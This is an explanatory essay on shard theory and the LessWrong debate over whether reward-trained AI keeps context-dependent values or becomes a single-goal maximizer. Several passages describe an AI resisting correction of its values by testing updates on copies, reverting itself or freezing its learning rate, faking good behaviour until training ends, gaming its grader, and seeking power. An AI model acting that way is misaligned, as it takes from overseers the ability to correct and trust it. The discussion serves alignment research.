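# Critiques of shard theory on LessWrong, and the replies of Turner and Pope

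## What shard theory claims

Shard theory is a research programme about where values come from. It is part of AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue what people want. Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) proposed that a mind trained by reward ends up with many separate values, each tied to the situations in which it formed, rather than one overall goal. They made the proposal in *Shard Theory*, a series of posts that began in July of that year. Quintin Pope was then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner was a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. They used people as their main example because they thought the way a child acquires values holds lessons for training an AI.

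Most of the argument about shard theory took place on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the early thinking about AI risk appeared, and on its sister site, the Alignment Forum. The critics, several close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think that an AI able to examine its own values might discard those its trainers hoped for. They expect a single goal to replace the AI's mix of values as it grows more capable. Some also doubt that human childhood can teach us much about machines.

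### How a shard forms

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and feedback. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent so that whatever led to high reward becomes more likely in similar circumstances. Working out which earlier computations to strengthen is called credit assignment.

Pope and Turner's standard example is a baby who gets juice in its mouth while flailing about. The sugar activates an innate reward circuit, and credit assignment strengthens whatever the brain was doing just before, such as seeing a pouch straight ahead and reaching for it. The baby is then more likely to reach the next time a pouch appears straight ahead. At this stage the behaviour is hardly more than a reflex. The baby is also learning to predict its surroundings, which builds a world model, an internal picture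 of what exists and what leads to what. Once that model includes juice, reinforcement can attach to the thought of juice instead of to a patch of colour, and the baby will turn around for a pouch it can no longer see.

A shard is a learned influence on decisions, formed by past reinforcement, that is active in some contexts and not in others. In CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a friend's smile triggers reward, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke. Small shards can also combine. In David Udell's overview, *Shard Theory* (2022), a baby's crying brings a lollipop within reach, so the crying and the grabbing both gain strength and become parts of one larger circuit.

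Pope and Turner describe shards that are active at the same time as "bidding" for plans. An active juice shard raises the chance of choosing plans that the world model predicts will end in juice. "Bidding" is a loose metaphor, since the theory does not specify what form a bid takes or how the brain adds the bids up.

Shard theory makes three assumptions about the brain. First, the cortex, which does most of the thinking, learns nearly everything from scratch. Second, it learns partly by self-supervised prediction, guessing what the senses will deliver next and correcting the guess. Third, it also learns by reinforcement, from fairly simple reward circuits that the genome specifies.

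Pope qualified these claims in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, saying that the genome does structure the cortex at birth, but that this structure carries little information about behaviour. Pope said a few behaviours are innate, such as flinching from pain and a tendency of the eyes to follow faces. Pope also rejected the blank slate, estimating as a first guess that genes and environment each account for about half of a behavioural trait, with the genes acting mainly through the reward circuits. For example, a person whose reward circuits respond strongly to sugar will probably grow up liking sweets, even though no gene encodes a liking for ice cream.

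One animal experiment is harder for the simple account to explain. Researchers sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. The researchers then injected a compound that mimics severe salt deprivation, and the rats went straight to the sprayer, even though they had only had bad experiences with it. Pope's explanation is that the genome sets up a predictor for the taste of salt, learning connects that predictor to the sprayer, and a hardwired rule makes the sprayer attractive when the body is short of salt. This is plausible, but it lets the genome produce behaviour that no past reward had strengthened, which the baby-and-juice story doesn't allow for.

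### Reward is not the optimization target

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argued that although reward builds an agent's values, the finished agent generally will not value reward itself. The post defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably picks reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. Someone eating pizza with friends is mostly thinking about the friends and the pizza, so credit assignment strengthens those thoughts. It strengthens thoughts about reward only if the person was already having them.

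The mathematics of a basic training algorithm helps here. In REINFORCE, one of the oldest methods of its type, the change to the network's weights after an action is

Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

where θ stands for the weights, α is a step size, R is the reward that followed, and π(a | s) is the probability the network gave to action a in situation s. Reward enters as a multiplier on a change to the weights. Nothing in the formula puts a representation of R inside the network, let alone a desire for it.

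Turner applies this to a robot that a human trains to put away trash by pressing a reward button. Suppose the robot works out what the button does. Pressing it would make the robot care about button-pressing, and then the trash would not get put away. A robot that cares about putting away trash therefore has a reason not to press the button.

Training selects for agents that get high reward, but Turner argues that it doesn't follow that those agents want reward. He says training selects just as strongly for anything that reliably goes along with reward, such as getting the trash into the bin, and that evolution selected for reproductive fitness without producing animals that aim at fitness. The logic seems right, but it doesn't settle how likely training is to produce an agent that wants reward. As training covers more kinds of task, fewer things go along with reward in all of them, and an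 agent that aims at reward directly starts to look like the simplest fit.

A note from September 2023 restricts Turner's post to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust the agent's action probabilities directly, without planning through a separate model of the world. Turner expects capable agents to have some weaker, secondary values around reward, and grants that a broad curriculum might reinforce reward-focused thinking. The post does not analyse reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model, which is how developers now build most leading systems. One respondent to the LessWrong question *When is reward ever the optimization target* argues that Turner's thesis fails even for model-free policy gradient methods, because training can produce a second learning algorithm inside the network.

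Later evidence from language models mostly favours the critics. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions more often did what they believed the grader wanted. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* likewise reports early signs of motivations resembling reward-seeking, but warns that an AI might instead want something related, such as being deployed. Turner argues that different motives can produce the same behaviour, so a model that games its grader need not value the reward signal for its own sake. That distinction is valid, but it offers less reassurance about what such a model will do than the 2022 post did.

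### Nine theses, and a concession

Shard theory is really a bundle of claims, and someone can accept some of them without the rest. In December 2022 Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher outside the shard theory team, separated out nine. In paraphrase:

1. Shards make up an agent.
2. Most shards steer toward things in the agent's world model, and not toward raw sensations or reward.
3. Active shards bid for plans in ways that reinforcement has shaped.
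4. The reward function is a poor guide to what the trained agent pursues.
5. Agentic shards will seize power.
6. An agent's final values depend heavily on the path of its training and rather little on its architecture.
7. Trainers can reliably shape those values by changing when they give reward.
8. "Goal misgeneralization", in which a trained agent competently pursues a goal its designers did not intend, is not a separate problem for alignment.
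9. The theory describes well how humans form values.

Only the last claim is about people. The others are about trained agents in general and could hold for neural networks even if the account of the brain is wrong. AI systems may be closer to blank slates than babies are. Chan thought that if the theory failed for humans, that would still badly damage the programme's credibility, since humans inspired it.

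Shard theory's claim that a trained agent need not pursue its reward function was already widely accepted in 2022. A far bolder claim is that trainers can work backwards from the values they want to a training schedule that produces them. Most of the theory's practical promise depends on this second claim. Chan doubted that anyone could do this in practice, and pointed to tiny networks that learned different internal solutions to the same arithmetic task when only the random starting point changed. Chan also complained that nobody had defined a shard precisely enough to find one in a network.

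The thesis about agentic shards already supports part of the critics' case. An agentic shard pursues a specific goal strategically across many contexts, while a simpler shard only reacts. For example, a "be healthy" shard might steer a person away from the candy store, so that the candy shard never activates, gets no reinforcement, and slowly loses influence. In Chan's toy model, each shard has a score, and the agent follows each shard with a probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Two shards with equal scores each get half the decisions, but once one leads by five points, the other gets fewer than one in a hundred.

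According to shard theory, the patchwork of influences is not stable. Training begins with many reactive influences, and control gradually shifts to the few that plan. People still disagree about how far this shift goes and whether the values people care about are among those that gain control.

### Why MIRI expected maximizers

MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. For years its main research was agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would reason, make decisions and think about itself. That work centers on the utility maximizer, an agent that always chooses the option with the highest expected score on one fixed utility function. A utility function gives each outcome a score, which an agent could use to rank all its options. In symbols, a utility maximizer picks the action a that maximizes Σ P(o |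 a) · U(o), the sum over outcomes o of each outcome's probability times its score.

The usual reason given for expecting a real machine to resemble this is a coherence argument. For example, a traveller might prefer Paris to Rome, Oslo to Paris, and Rome to Oslo, and be willing to pay a euro for each improvement. Starting with a ticket to Rome, the traveller pays to swap it for Paris, then for Oslo, then for Rome again. The traveller now holds the original ticket and is three euros poorer, which is worse by the traveller's own standards. Philosophers call this a money pump. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if an agent's preferences over gambles avoid such cycles and meet a few other conditions, such as that the agent can compare any two options, then the agent chooses as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function.

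Inconsistent preferences waste resources. A capable AI will notice the waste and, if it can modify itself, fix it. Writers in this tradition therefore expected capable minds to become maximizers, however they started out.

Context-dependent values can be coherent. A single utility function can represent wanting juice when thirsty and sleep when tired, provided the outcomes it scores include the state of one's body. The values become incoherent when the choice between the same two outcomes changes with the surroundings. Udell describes a drinker who stays away from bars but binges once a drink is in sight. Like the traveller with the tickets, this person gives something up to avoid alcohol and later gives something up to get it. Udell presents shards as the form a utility function takes in a limited mind, whose behavior would come to resemble maximization if the shards bargained well enough.

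The theorem describes an agent whose preferences are already consistent, and does not guarantee that training will produce one. An agent with cyclic preferences also loses nothing by them if nobody ever offers it the losing series of trades. On AXRP, Pope went further and dismissed some of the older alignment theory as coming from "frames that very much did not predict deep learning."

### Cheese in a maze

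Chan had suggested looking for shards in small networks that other researchers had already trained, and Turner's group did so within months. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network with 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers that steers a mouse through mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five region at the top right. In testing it could be anywhere, and the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

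The team collected about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner diverge, so that the mouse has to choose. Three distances (cheese to corner, and fork to cheese measured both in steps and in a straight line) predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The network's choice of goal therefore depends at least partly on the maze's layout.

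If the mouse simply maximized discounted reward, its behavior would depend on how many steps away the cheese was, but not on the straight-line distance through the walls. In an earlier post of the same title (2023), Turner, Grietzer, Mini and colleagues reported that they had used shard theory to predict that visual closeness would matter too, much as seeing a juice pouch activates the juice shard. A follow-up analysis that corrected for overlap among the distance measures found only weak evidence for this effect. The later paper still reports the effect after controlling for the number of steps, and finds mostly similar patterns in more than a dozen related networks.

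The researchers then examined a layer halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations, and 11 of them appeared to track the cheese's location. When the researchers replaced the activations in those 11 channels with values from a maze whose cheese was elsewhere, the most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases. With values from a maze whose cheese was in the same place, it changed in 11%. They could also steer the mouse by setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to +5.5, which often drew it toward the corresponding part of the maze.

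This control was only partial. The mouse was hard to steer to some squares, and moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must contain cheese-seeking machinery that the team did not find. A commenter on the earlier post asked why these channels should count as part of a motivation, when they might only record where the cheese is. One reply was that any motivation will turn out to consist of parts that seem only to keep records. That may be so, but the edits then show that the researchers can move the network's target, which would also be possible if cheese were its only goal. The evidence for several goals is the mouse's behaviour at the forks. Even there, the team had to revise its first interpretation, that the mouse had two simple goals, because in some mazes it goes to neither the cheese nor the corner.

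In the dispute with MIRI, the study is early evidence only for shard theory's starting point, the prediction that reinforcement learning can leave a network with goals that vary by context. The critics' argument is about agents that have memory from one step to the next and can examine and change their own values, and this network can do neither.

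## Soares on the diamond plan: which values survive reflection

Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (October 2022) describes in detail how an invented AI might be trained to want diamonds. The AI has memory and can rewrite itself, but it still wants diamonds as it grows more intelligent, and it eventually makes a great many. Diamonds stand in for human values because they are simple, so nobody has to settle what a good future looks like. The AI kills everyone, which Turner accepts because the exercise tests only whether it pursues what its trainers chose. He wanted to show that ordinary techniques might be enough to give an AI a chosen value that lasts. He did not mean the story as a forecast, and he thought language models were a likelier route to general intelligence than the robot in the story.

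### The training story

Training begins with self-supervised learning on several kinds of data, which gives the AI a world model that includes a concept of diamond. The AI then learns to control a robot body by imitating people in a simulation, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the AI receives reward when it approaches a diamond. Since the network already has a concept of diamond, Turner expects this to strengthen a simple rule of moving towards a diamond when one is nearby, which is the beginning of a diamond shard.

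The same rewards could also strengthen a rule about shiny objects. So the trainers put other things in front of the AI, such as a sapphire, five chairs, or a white shiny object that isn't a diamond, and penalize it for approaching them. They do this early, before the AI knows that it is in training, so it can't fake the right behaviour to protect some other goal.

The trainers also let the AI choose between two diamonds for certain and a 50% chance of five, which is worth 2.5 diamonds on average. They reward the gamble and penalize the sure thing, to strengthen the computations that go for more diamonds.

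The tasks then get harder, starting with walking to a diamond and progressing to winning simulated chess games and solving real-world mazes, with a diamond at the end of each. Each kind of task strengthens the skill it requires, such as chess-playing or maze-solving, but diamonds are present at every reward, so the diamond shard gains the most and becomes active in most situations. Other shards also grow, including one for seeking power, which grows because power helps with many tasks.

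At some point the AI begins to reflect, examining its own values and deciding which to keep, change or drop. In the story this happens because the AI is still learning to predict what it will observe, which depends on what it will do. Turner gives the example of someone who wants pretzels only when a bag is in sight. If they forget this and plan to walk past the bag and out of the house, they will wrongly predict that they will leave without eating any. The AI likewise learns which shards influence which decisions, and how further training would alter them.

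The AI can now foresee value drift, a change in its values caused by further training or experience. Seeking power keeps proving useful, so each round of training strengthens the power-seeking shard relative to the others. An AI that mostly wants diamonds predicts that this drift will lead to fewer diamonds, and acts to prevent it. Unlike human alignment researchers, it has access to its own workings, so it might test each update on a copy of itself, go back to an earlier version, or set its own learning rate to zero until a harmful update has passed.

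The last step is what Turner calls a values handshake, a bargain among the agent's shards that replaces their conflicts with one stable policy. For example, the AI might miss a brief chance to acquire 100 distant diamonds because it is near a few others and its shard for looking at diamonds is active. It could have acquired the distant ones first and looked at the nearby ones afterwards. The AI rewrites itself to remove such conflicts and settles on a single utility function that gives diamonds heavy weight.

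### The problem MIRI had posed

MIRI already had a diamond problem of its own. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asked for a formula for an agent that would create about as much diamond as physically possible, if it ran on an impossibly large but finite computer. He defined diamond as carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and scored a whole history of the universe by the total time that carbon atoms spend in that state. In symbols,

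U(h) = Σᵢ ∫ bᵢ(τ) dτ

where the sum runs over the carbon atoms in history h, τ is time measured along atom i's path, and bᵢ is 1 while the atom has exactly four carbon neighbours and 0 otherwise.

By assuming a goal this precise and almost unlimited computing power, Yudkowsky could set aside the complexity of human values and study the difficulties that remained. The agent might discover that physics differs from what its designers assumed, and would then have to work out what counts as diamond in its new model of the world. It would also have to reason about any agents it builds and about itself, since the computer it runs on is part of the world.

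Turner was not trying to solve this problem. In a note added to his post in December 2022, he wrote that getting an agent to settle on optimizing one such quantity seems "extremely hard and anti-natural". The AI in his plan would make lots of diamonds but care about other things too. He saw this as equivalent to an AI that really helps people but also has other goals.

Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, replied to the plan within days. He held it to the older standard, by which an AI that makes a decent amount of diamond while spending many resources on other things does not solve MIRI's problem. He argued that even a partial success would teach little about how to aim a mind at a target in general. Turner answered that "use deep learning" is good advice for anyone building an image recognizer, even though it doesn't explain what the trained network does inside. This part of the disagreement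 is mostly about what counts as progress, but Soares also raised objections that should trouble someone who only wants a lot of diamonds.

### Soares's three objections

Soares thought that rewarding a robot for approaching diamonds would produce an unintelligent robot that approaches diamonds, because training focused on diamonds would never require it to learn to think. Turner replied that his curriculum does demand thought, since it can put a diamond at the end of any task that leaves plenty of room for skill. He also suggested that the AI might surpass the people it had imitated if reinforcement rearranged the skills it learned from them, much as simple statistical formulas often beat human experts by weighing the same features better. Turner conceded that this would take a lot of data. Developers now build most leading systems in roughly this way, using imitation and then reinforcement,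 so Soares's objection looks like the weakest of the three.

Soares's second objection was that training on hard tasks would also give the AI unwanted goals. If the AI has to think in order to succeed, reward will strengthen whatever helps it think, such as a drive to understand the world or to use its memory efficiently. Even the goals that involve diamonds might be near misses, such as a liking for glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or being close to diamonds. Turner was content for the AI to have other values as well, and asked why the near misses should replace the diamond goal when they could exist beside it. He agreed that the right shard might not form, which was one of his main worries, but thought fairly simple interventions would probably be enough to produce it.

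The swapped objects guard fairly well against the AI learning to value glittering things, but they don't stop it from learning to value being near diamonds, because the trainers reward it for exactly that. A commenter on Turner's post noticed that arguably none of the training rewards the AI for creating new diamonds, and that the AI might even come to dislike distant ones. The commenter suggested rewarding the AI for the total amount of diamond in its environment, which Turner could adopt without giving up anything important.

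The same commenter pointed out that human labellers make systematic mistakes, which are a harder problem to patch. A shard that tracks their mistakes as well as the diamonds will earn more reward than one that tracks only diamonds. Another participant expected the AI to end up with both shards, along with many other slightly different ideas of what a diamond is. This did little to reassure the first commenter, because if every one of those ideas is a bit wrong, some outcome may satisfy all of them without being what the trainers wanted.

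Soares's third objection was that these stray goals would wreck the plan once the AI began to reflect. Its final values would depend heavily on how it resolved conflicts among its goals, and it could resolve them in more than one way. Most people could not bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one by one, yet a person can drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency might decide to care about distant people as much as those in front of them, or to care no more about the people in front of them than about an abstract crowd.

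Soares also described a person who enjoys attacking an outgroup but feels slightly uneasy about it. The enjoyment is stronger than the unease, but we can't conclude from this that it will survive reflection. This is a difficulty for Turner's training story, which is largely about making the diamond shard strong. Soares found no argument in the post that the AI would settle on diamonds rather than on what its many other shards value.

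### A strong diamond shard

Turner thought Soares had looked at the wrong part of the post and missed the passages on value drift and the values handshake. Suppose the AI chooses mainly by predicting which option leads to more diamonds, and it considers adopting a utility function that would stop it from making them. It predicts that this would lead to fewer diamonds, so it rejects the change. For the same reason, a loving parent would refuse a pill that would end their love for their children.

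This is a good argument if its premise holds, and a toy calculation shows how much depends on the premise. Say the AI scores each possible change m to itself by

S(m) = Σ wᵢ · Vᵢ(m)

where Vᵢ(m) is how much the change advances the aims of shard i, and wᵢ is that shard's influence on this particular decision. (Shard theory does not commit itself to a sum like this.) Consider a change that costs the diamond shard 10 points and gains the power-seeking shard 4. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3 the total is −5.8, and the AI rejects the change. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8 it is +1.2, and the AI goes ahead. The weights that matter are the ones in force while the AI is thinking about its own values, and these could be quite different from the ones in force when a diamond is in front of it.

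Turner said he expected the AI to keep making lots of diamonds if it had a strong diamond shard at the time of the handshake. Soares doubted that training would produce a diamond shard at all.

An AI that protects its goals will protect the wrong ones just as carefully. Soares predicted that the AI would fill the universe with something that isn't actually diamond, and Turner asked why the diamond shard would not simply bid against such a plan. The shard would do so if it had formed around the right concept, but an AI that had instead learned to value closeness to diamonds would protect that value from correction.

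On the outgroup example, Turner thought that loudness is some evidence that a value will last, but that a shard also has to be active during reflection, across many situations. He argued that people manage to get rid of hostility to an outgroup because it directly opposes other powerful shards, such as kindness and empathy. A diamond shard and a staple shard would only compete for materials, so they could trade, perhaps by using one kind of comet for diamonds and another for staples. Turner added that the outcome might be different, and called the general worry "live and legit".

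The distinction between opposed values and values that compete for resources makes the diamond case look better than Soares allowed. It helps less with human values, since mercy and revenge, for example, often require opposite actions. Turner himself expected the argument to be harder to make for human values than for diamonds.

One LessWrong commenter instead expected the AI's final values to come mostly from the one or few shards most involved in reflection. A shard for doing science or seeking power would have an advantage because it is already tied to the planning used in reflection. People who feel an urge to eat ice cream whenever they see it usually plan around the urge rather than conclude that eating ice cream is a fundamental moral good. The commenter feared that an AI would plan around many of its safety properties in the same way.

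Turner could point out that in his story the diamond shard also takes part in planning, since nearly every plan the AI learned to make ended at a diamond. But in the same story, the power-seeking shard is active in most situations too. Another commenter suggested treating reflection as a context like any other, in which trainers could reward the AI for concluding that it wants more diamonds. This commenter was unsure how far rewarding diamonds in mazes would make the diamond shard active during self-examination. That is the right question, and nobody in the exchange had data on it.

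Turner had already listed a version of this problem among his open questions, asking how to make sure that other shards do not remove the diamond shard. He thought answering it would probably take a better theory of how values form. One reader complained that shard theory has a "big hole in the middle" because it does not explain how simple reflexes become shards that negotiate almost like rational agents. Turner agreed that the gap was substantial. The gap matters for the handshake because Turner's post allows that a weak shard might never connect to the AI's planning, in which case it would have no influence on the bargain.

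### Erasing desires to become consistent

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies the brain's learning algorithms, accepts more of shard theory than Soares does. He agrees that reinforcement learning tends to give an agent desires that don't fit together, at least when the agent plans with a model of the world. He also agrees that an agent with enough foresight and self-awareness will tend to protect its current desires.

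Soares's narrower objection is that an AI might make itself more consistent by eliminating some of its desires, possibly including the desire for humans to flourish. People try to do this with their appetite for junk food or their cruel impulses. They don't need access to their own brain tissue, because the ordinary tricks for breaking a habit are a form of self-modification, a deliberate change to one's own motives or workings. People do something similar in moral philosophy when they accept an unpleasant conclusion to keep a principle.

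Turner's argument about value drift does little to resolve this problem. Foresight leads an agent to protect the desires that control its decisions, and the agent may sacrifice its other desires to do so. One person who answered Byrnes expected to do this if they could modify themselves. They would keep a few goals, such as having a positive impact, perhaps gaining money or power, and becoming extremely good at some skill, and would discard their desires for good food and revenge. It worried them that the goals they would keep felt more like things to maximize.

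Byrnes considered giving the AI a strong preference against erasing its own desires, which he calls a meta-preference because it is a preference about the AI's own preferences. Another reply argued that this is not a separate problem, because reinforcement shapes how values interact as well as the values themselves. According to that reply, trainers who understood how reinforcement shapes values could also steer how those values interact.

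Byrnes agreed that the same learning algorithm would produce both, but he thought meta-preferences would be harder to train. When an AI is attending to something it can see, its trainers can guess what it is thinking about and time the reward accordingly. When it is thinking about its own motives, they have no such clue, and he suspected they would need powerful tools for reading its internal states. This also counts against the suggestion to reward the AI for reaching the right conclusions while it reflects, since the trainers would first have to know that it was reflecting and what it had concluded. Byrnes called the task a promising thing to look into, but no reason for general optimism until someone had a plan for it.

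### The choices the plan leaves open

Alignment researcher Charlie Steiner complained more broadly in *Shard theory alignment has important, often-overlooked free parameters* (2023) that Turner tells trainers to choose a curriculum and a reward signal that will produce good shards, but not how to choose them. For an AI meant to share human values, trainers would have to decide which people or groups it should learn to help, over what timescale, and what to reward when it faces an ethical dilemma, and different choices would produce different shards.

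How quickly the training environments become complex also matters. If every environment is simple, the AI can succeed with rules that never refer to people. If the environments get complex too quickly, it may learn rules that are better than nothing but not what the trainers intended. As an extreme example, Steiner imagined teaching someone chess by having them play a top chess program repeatedly, with a reward for each piece they capture. They would learn to trade pieces rather than to win.

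Steiner was most doubtful about the timing of reflection. An AI that becomes reflective too early will lock in simple goals that nobody wants, and one that becomes reflective too late will already have found ways to exploit flaws in the reward signal. Steiner saw no way yet for the trainers to work out the right moment or control when the AI becomes reflective.

Turner replied that he had listed many of these uncertainties himself, and that Steiner's original title, which said that shard theory alignment "requires magic", was misleading. He also doubted that only a narrow range of choices would work. Values might form so robustly that the obvious ways of training an AI would succeed, perhaps because agents readily pick up many values, a good number of which involve caring about people. In that case, success would require no further research, though nobody could yet be confident of it.

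Steiner asked how anyone would find out that values form so robustly. Developers have to decide whether to rely on a method before they see the result, though Turner is right that a method can work before anyone understands why. Steiner added that a process is only robust to some range of choices, and that people who think about the problem in the wrong terms may choose from outside that range. He proposed using Atari games and simulated robots to study how the choice of curriculum affects what an agent later pursues. Turner had suggested much the same research six months earlier.

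## Whether shards merge into a single utility maximizer

Turner's diamond AI ends with one utility function, which its shards negotiate among themselves. Many critics instead expect a single goal to take control and the shards to vanish or become its tools. In *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, nostalgebraist (2022) named this kind of agent a wrapper-mind, which holds one fixed goal in its outermost decision loop and uses all its abilities to serve that goal.

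In the comments, Pope argued that a human who maximized expected utility would be nothing like a wrapper-mind. Pope pictured "a negotiated equilibrium across our entire distribution over diverse values", which one function could describe even though no single value dominated. Vladimir Nesov expected AIs with messy values to build wrapper-minds or become them, because any other way of running the universe would waste most of its potential. Turner thought wrapper-minds "extremely unlikely to come into existence" and offered Nesov a bet about how trained networks work inside.

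### What varied training favours

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about alignment on LessWrong, accepted that shards describe a real stage in an AI's development but argued that training pushes the AI past it. The argument applies to any process, including evolution, that improves an agent in small steps according to some score. In a narrow environment, a few heuristics are enough, just as a calculator can do arithmetic without wanting anything. In a varied environment, any stand-in for the real target will eventually stop matching it, as the top-right corner did when Turner's group moved the cheese. If training includes enough of these situations, Ruthenis argued, only an agent that aims at the target itself will do well in all of them.

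Ruthenis also thought the agent would come to pursue only the target, meaning the goal that the rewards track, such as finding cheese, and not the reward signal. Ruthenis argued that some training situations leave the agent short of resources or with poor odds. Any effort it puts into another goal hurts its performance there, so the next update weakens that goal. After enough of these updates, the agent gathers whatever resources it can and uses them all for the target.

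The most detailed reply was apparently by Charles Foster, who largely sided with Turner and Pope. He distinguished the structure of an agent's motives from their content. He argued that a wrapper-mind could want something quite different from the target, understand what its trainers reward, and behave perfectly for as long as it has to. Training responds only to behaviour, so it would treat this agent the same as one that wants the target. Ruthenis answered that more varied training leaves fewer situations in which the agent would drop the pretence. Foster was not reassured, because trainers can cover only a tiny part of what an AI might meet, and they would be competing against an AI with a reason to find the rest.

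Foster also complained that Ruthenis's claim relied too heavily on the phrase "sufficiently diverse". If a highly trained agent doesn't pursue the target, Ruthenis can say that its training wasn't diverse enough, which makes the claim true by definition and useless for prediction. Even if the limit exists, it might take a trillion episodes to reach, and a clever AI could settle on some other goal during the first million and then stop its trainers from changing it.

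Ruthenis made the argument again without the limit, this time for an environment so complex that the agent can't store all the heuristics it needs. The agent has to invent new ones as it goes, and something has to aim them. Foster agreed that any capable agent needs this ability, but expected it to serve whatever the agent happened to want, just as people can plan towards almost anything. A mutation that turned all human planning towards leaving more descendants might spread if it appeared, but probably no small genetic change would produce it. Ruthenis replied that the ability could only have arisen by serving the target, and that training would have time to keep correcting its aim before the AI could interfere.

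Another participant noted that a collection of shards that succeeds at every training task also receives no further correction, so training could stop there. The participant asked whether Ruthenis meant only that variety pushes training towards wrapper-minds, alongside other effects, and Ruthenis agreed. That claim is hard to deny, but it is much weaker than the original claim that training would necessarily find an agent devoted to the target.

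### Working out what a shard is for

Ruthenis also reached the same conclusion through another argument, which depends on what an intelligent agent does with its own shards. Suppose someone bets that they can spend a night in a haunted house. They never picture the night in detail, so they don't think of spiders and their spider-avoiding shard doesn't activate. They wake with a spider on their nose. Had they explicitly known "I want to avoid spiders", they could have reasoned that an abandoned house probably has spiders and turned down the bet.

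*Value Formation*, Ruthenis's longer account, builds a model from cases like this. The agent starts with heuristics, each of which uses part of the world model to recommend an action with some strength. Training then gives the agent a general-purpose search, which takes a desired state of the world and returns actions that would bring it about. Connecting this search directly to the training objective would discard all the knowledge implicit in the heuristics, and a training process that makes only small, immediate improvements won't do that. So the heuristics direct the search at first.

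The agent can then use the search to run its heuristics on imagined situations, see which ones respond, and infer what goal each serves. For example, it could infer the goal "avoid ambush" from an urge to be on guard at crunching noises in a forest at night. Ruthenis expects the agent to treat that goal as a clue to a broader one, "avoid death", and to keep merging goals until one covers everything. The pressure to merge comes from the worry about money pumps, the time it takes to settle conflicts between dozens of goals, and the need to act sensibly in situations where none of the old heuristics apply.

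On this view, shards are a middle stage, and the final goal might surprise anyone who knew only the shards. Ruthenis imagined a kind person whose shards include "don't kill" and "cheer people up". The person compiles these shards into utilitarianism, which judges acts by their total effect on welfare, and then commits well-meant atrocities. Foster doubted that many children who start with kind values abandon them as thoughtful adults. Foster also thought that most people who adopt an ideology still make nearly all their decisions as they did before. Ruthenis replied that most people don't take their philosophies seriously, but that a superintelligence would.

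Foster mainly objected that the separate planner may not exist. A language model writes by producing a word, adding it to its input, and producing the next. Planning could work the same way, with shards reacting to a thought, producing another thought, and reacting to that. The spider shard would then work without a planner consulting it, because it responds to the idea of a spider whether the agent sees, remembers or imagines one. An agent without that shard could check a plan for spiders, find some, and carry out the plan anyway.

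This weakens the spider example less than it seems to. In the haunted house, the idea of a spider never came up, and Foster agreed that a shard can't object to something the agent hasn't thought of. An agent that has learned to ask "what will my shards dislike about this plan?" will do better. Ruthenis suggested that this habit, which doesn't require a separate module, might itself be a shard that gradually takes over the planning.

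The step from knowing a shard's aim to maximizing it is much shakier. Foster asked what it would mean to maximize "working hard", when the shard behind it is a set of tendencies to act in certain ways in certain settings. Ruthenis supposed that the world model contains a quantity for how hard the agent is working, and that the planner might decide it should be as high as possible, or perhaps above some level. Only the first is maximizing, since an agent that aims for a certain level has no reason to work harder once it is above it. When pressed on why a planner would reach either conclusion, Ruthenis admitted to being unsure of the mechanism.

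### Dogs and diamonds

Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong writer on decision theory, asked Turner whether an agent made of shards wouldn't eventually become something like a utility maximizer. Turner agreed that many such agents would, but called this "a somewhat mild statement". He gave the example of someone who cares about dogs and diamonds but daydreams about dogs at work, and so ends up with less of both. The two shards have a shared reason to stop interfering with each other. But in his account the shards choose the utility function, and they will reject one that leads to an outcome they can see is absurd, such as a universe filled half with tiny dog-like objects and half with diamond-like ones.

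Coherence does little to settle this question, as an invented example shows. An agent has ten hours, and each hour can produce one unit of dog care or one diamond. It loses three hours to switching between them and ends with four units of dog care and three diamonds. The table compares this result with some schedules that waste no time, and its last column scores each using a utility function that slightly favours dog care.

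| Schedule | Dog care | Diamonds | 1.1 × dog care + diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| With switching | 4 | 3 | 7.4 |
| No waste | 4 | 6 | 10.4 |
| No waste | 5 | 5 | 10.5 |
| No waste | 6 | 4 | 10.6 |
| No waste | 7 | 3 | 10.7 |
| Dogs only | 10 | 0 | 11.0 |

Every schedule from 4 and 6 to 7 and 3 is at least as good as the original for both shards. Coherence requires the agent to stop wasting hours but doesn't determine which of these schedules it adopts. Maximizing the weighted sum gives 10 and 0, which the diamond shard would oppose because it had three diamonds before the agent became consistent.

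The shards could pick a different function. John Nash's bargaining solution, a standard result in game theory, maximizes the product of each side's gain over what it gets without a deal. Here that product is (d − 4)(g − 3), where d is dog care and g is diamonds, and the best split is 5.5 and 4.5. If the conflict had left two units of dog care and five diamonds, the same rule would give 3.5 and 6.5. So a shard that does better in the conflict also does better in the bargain, and the final utility function reflects the balance of power that training produced.

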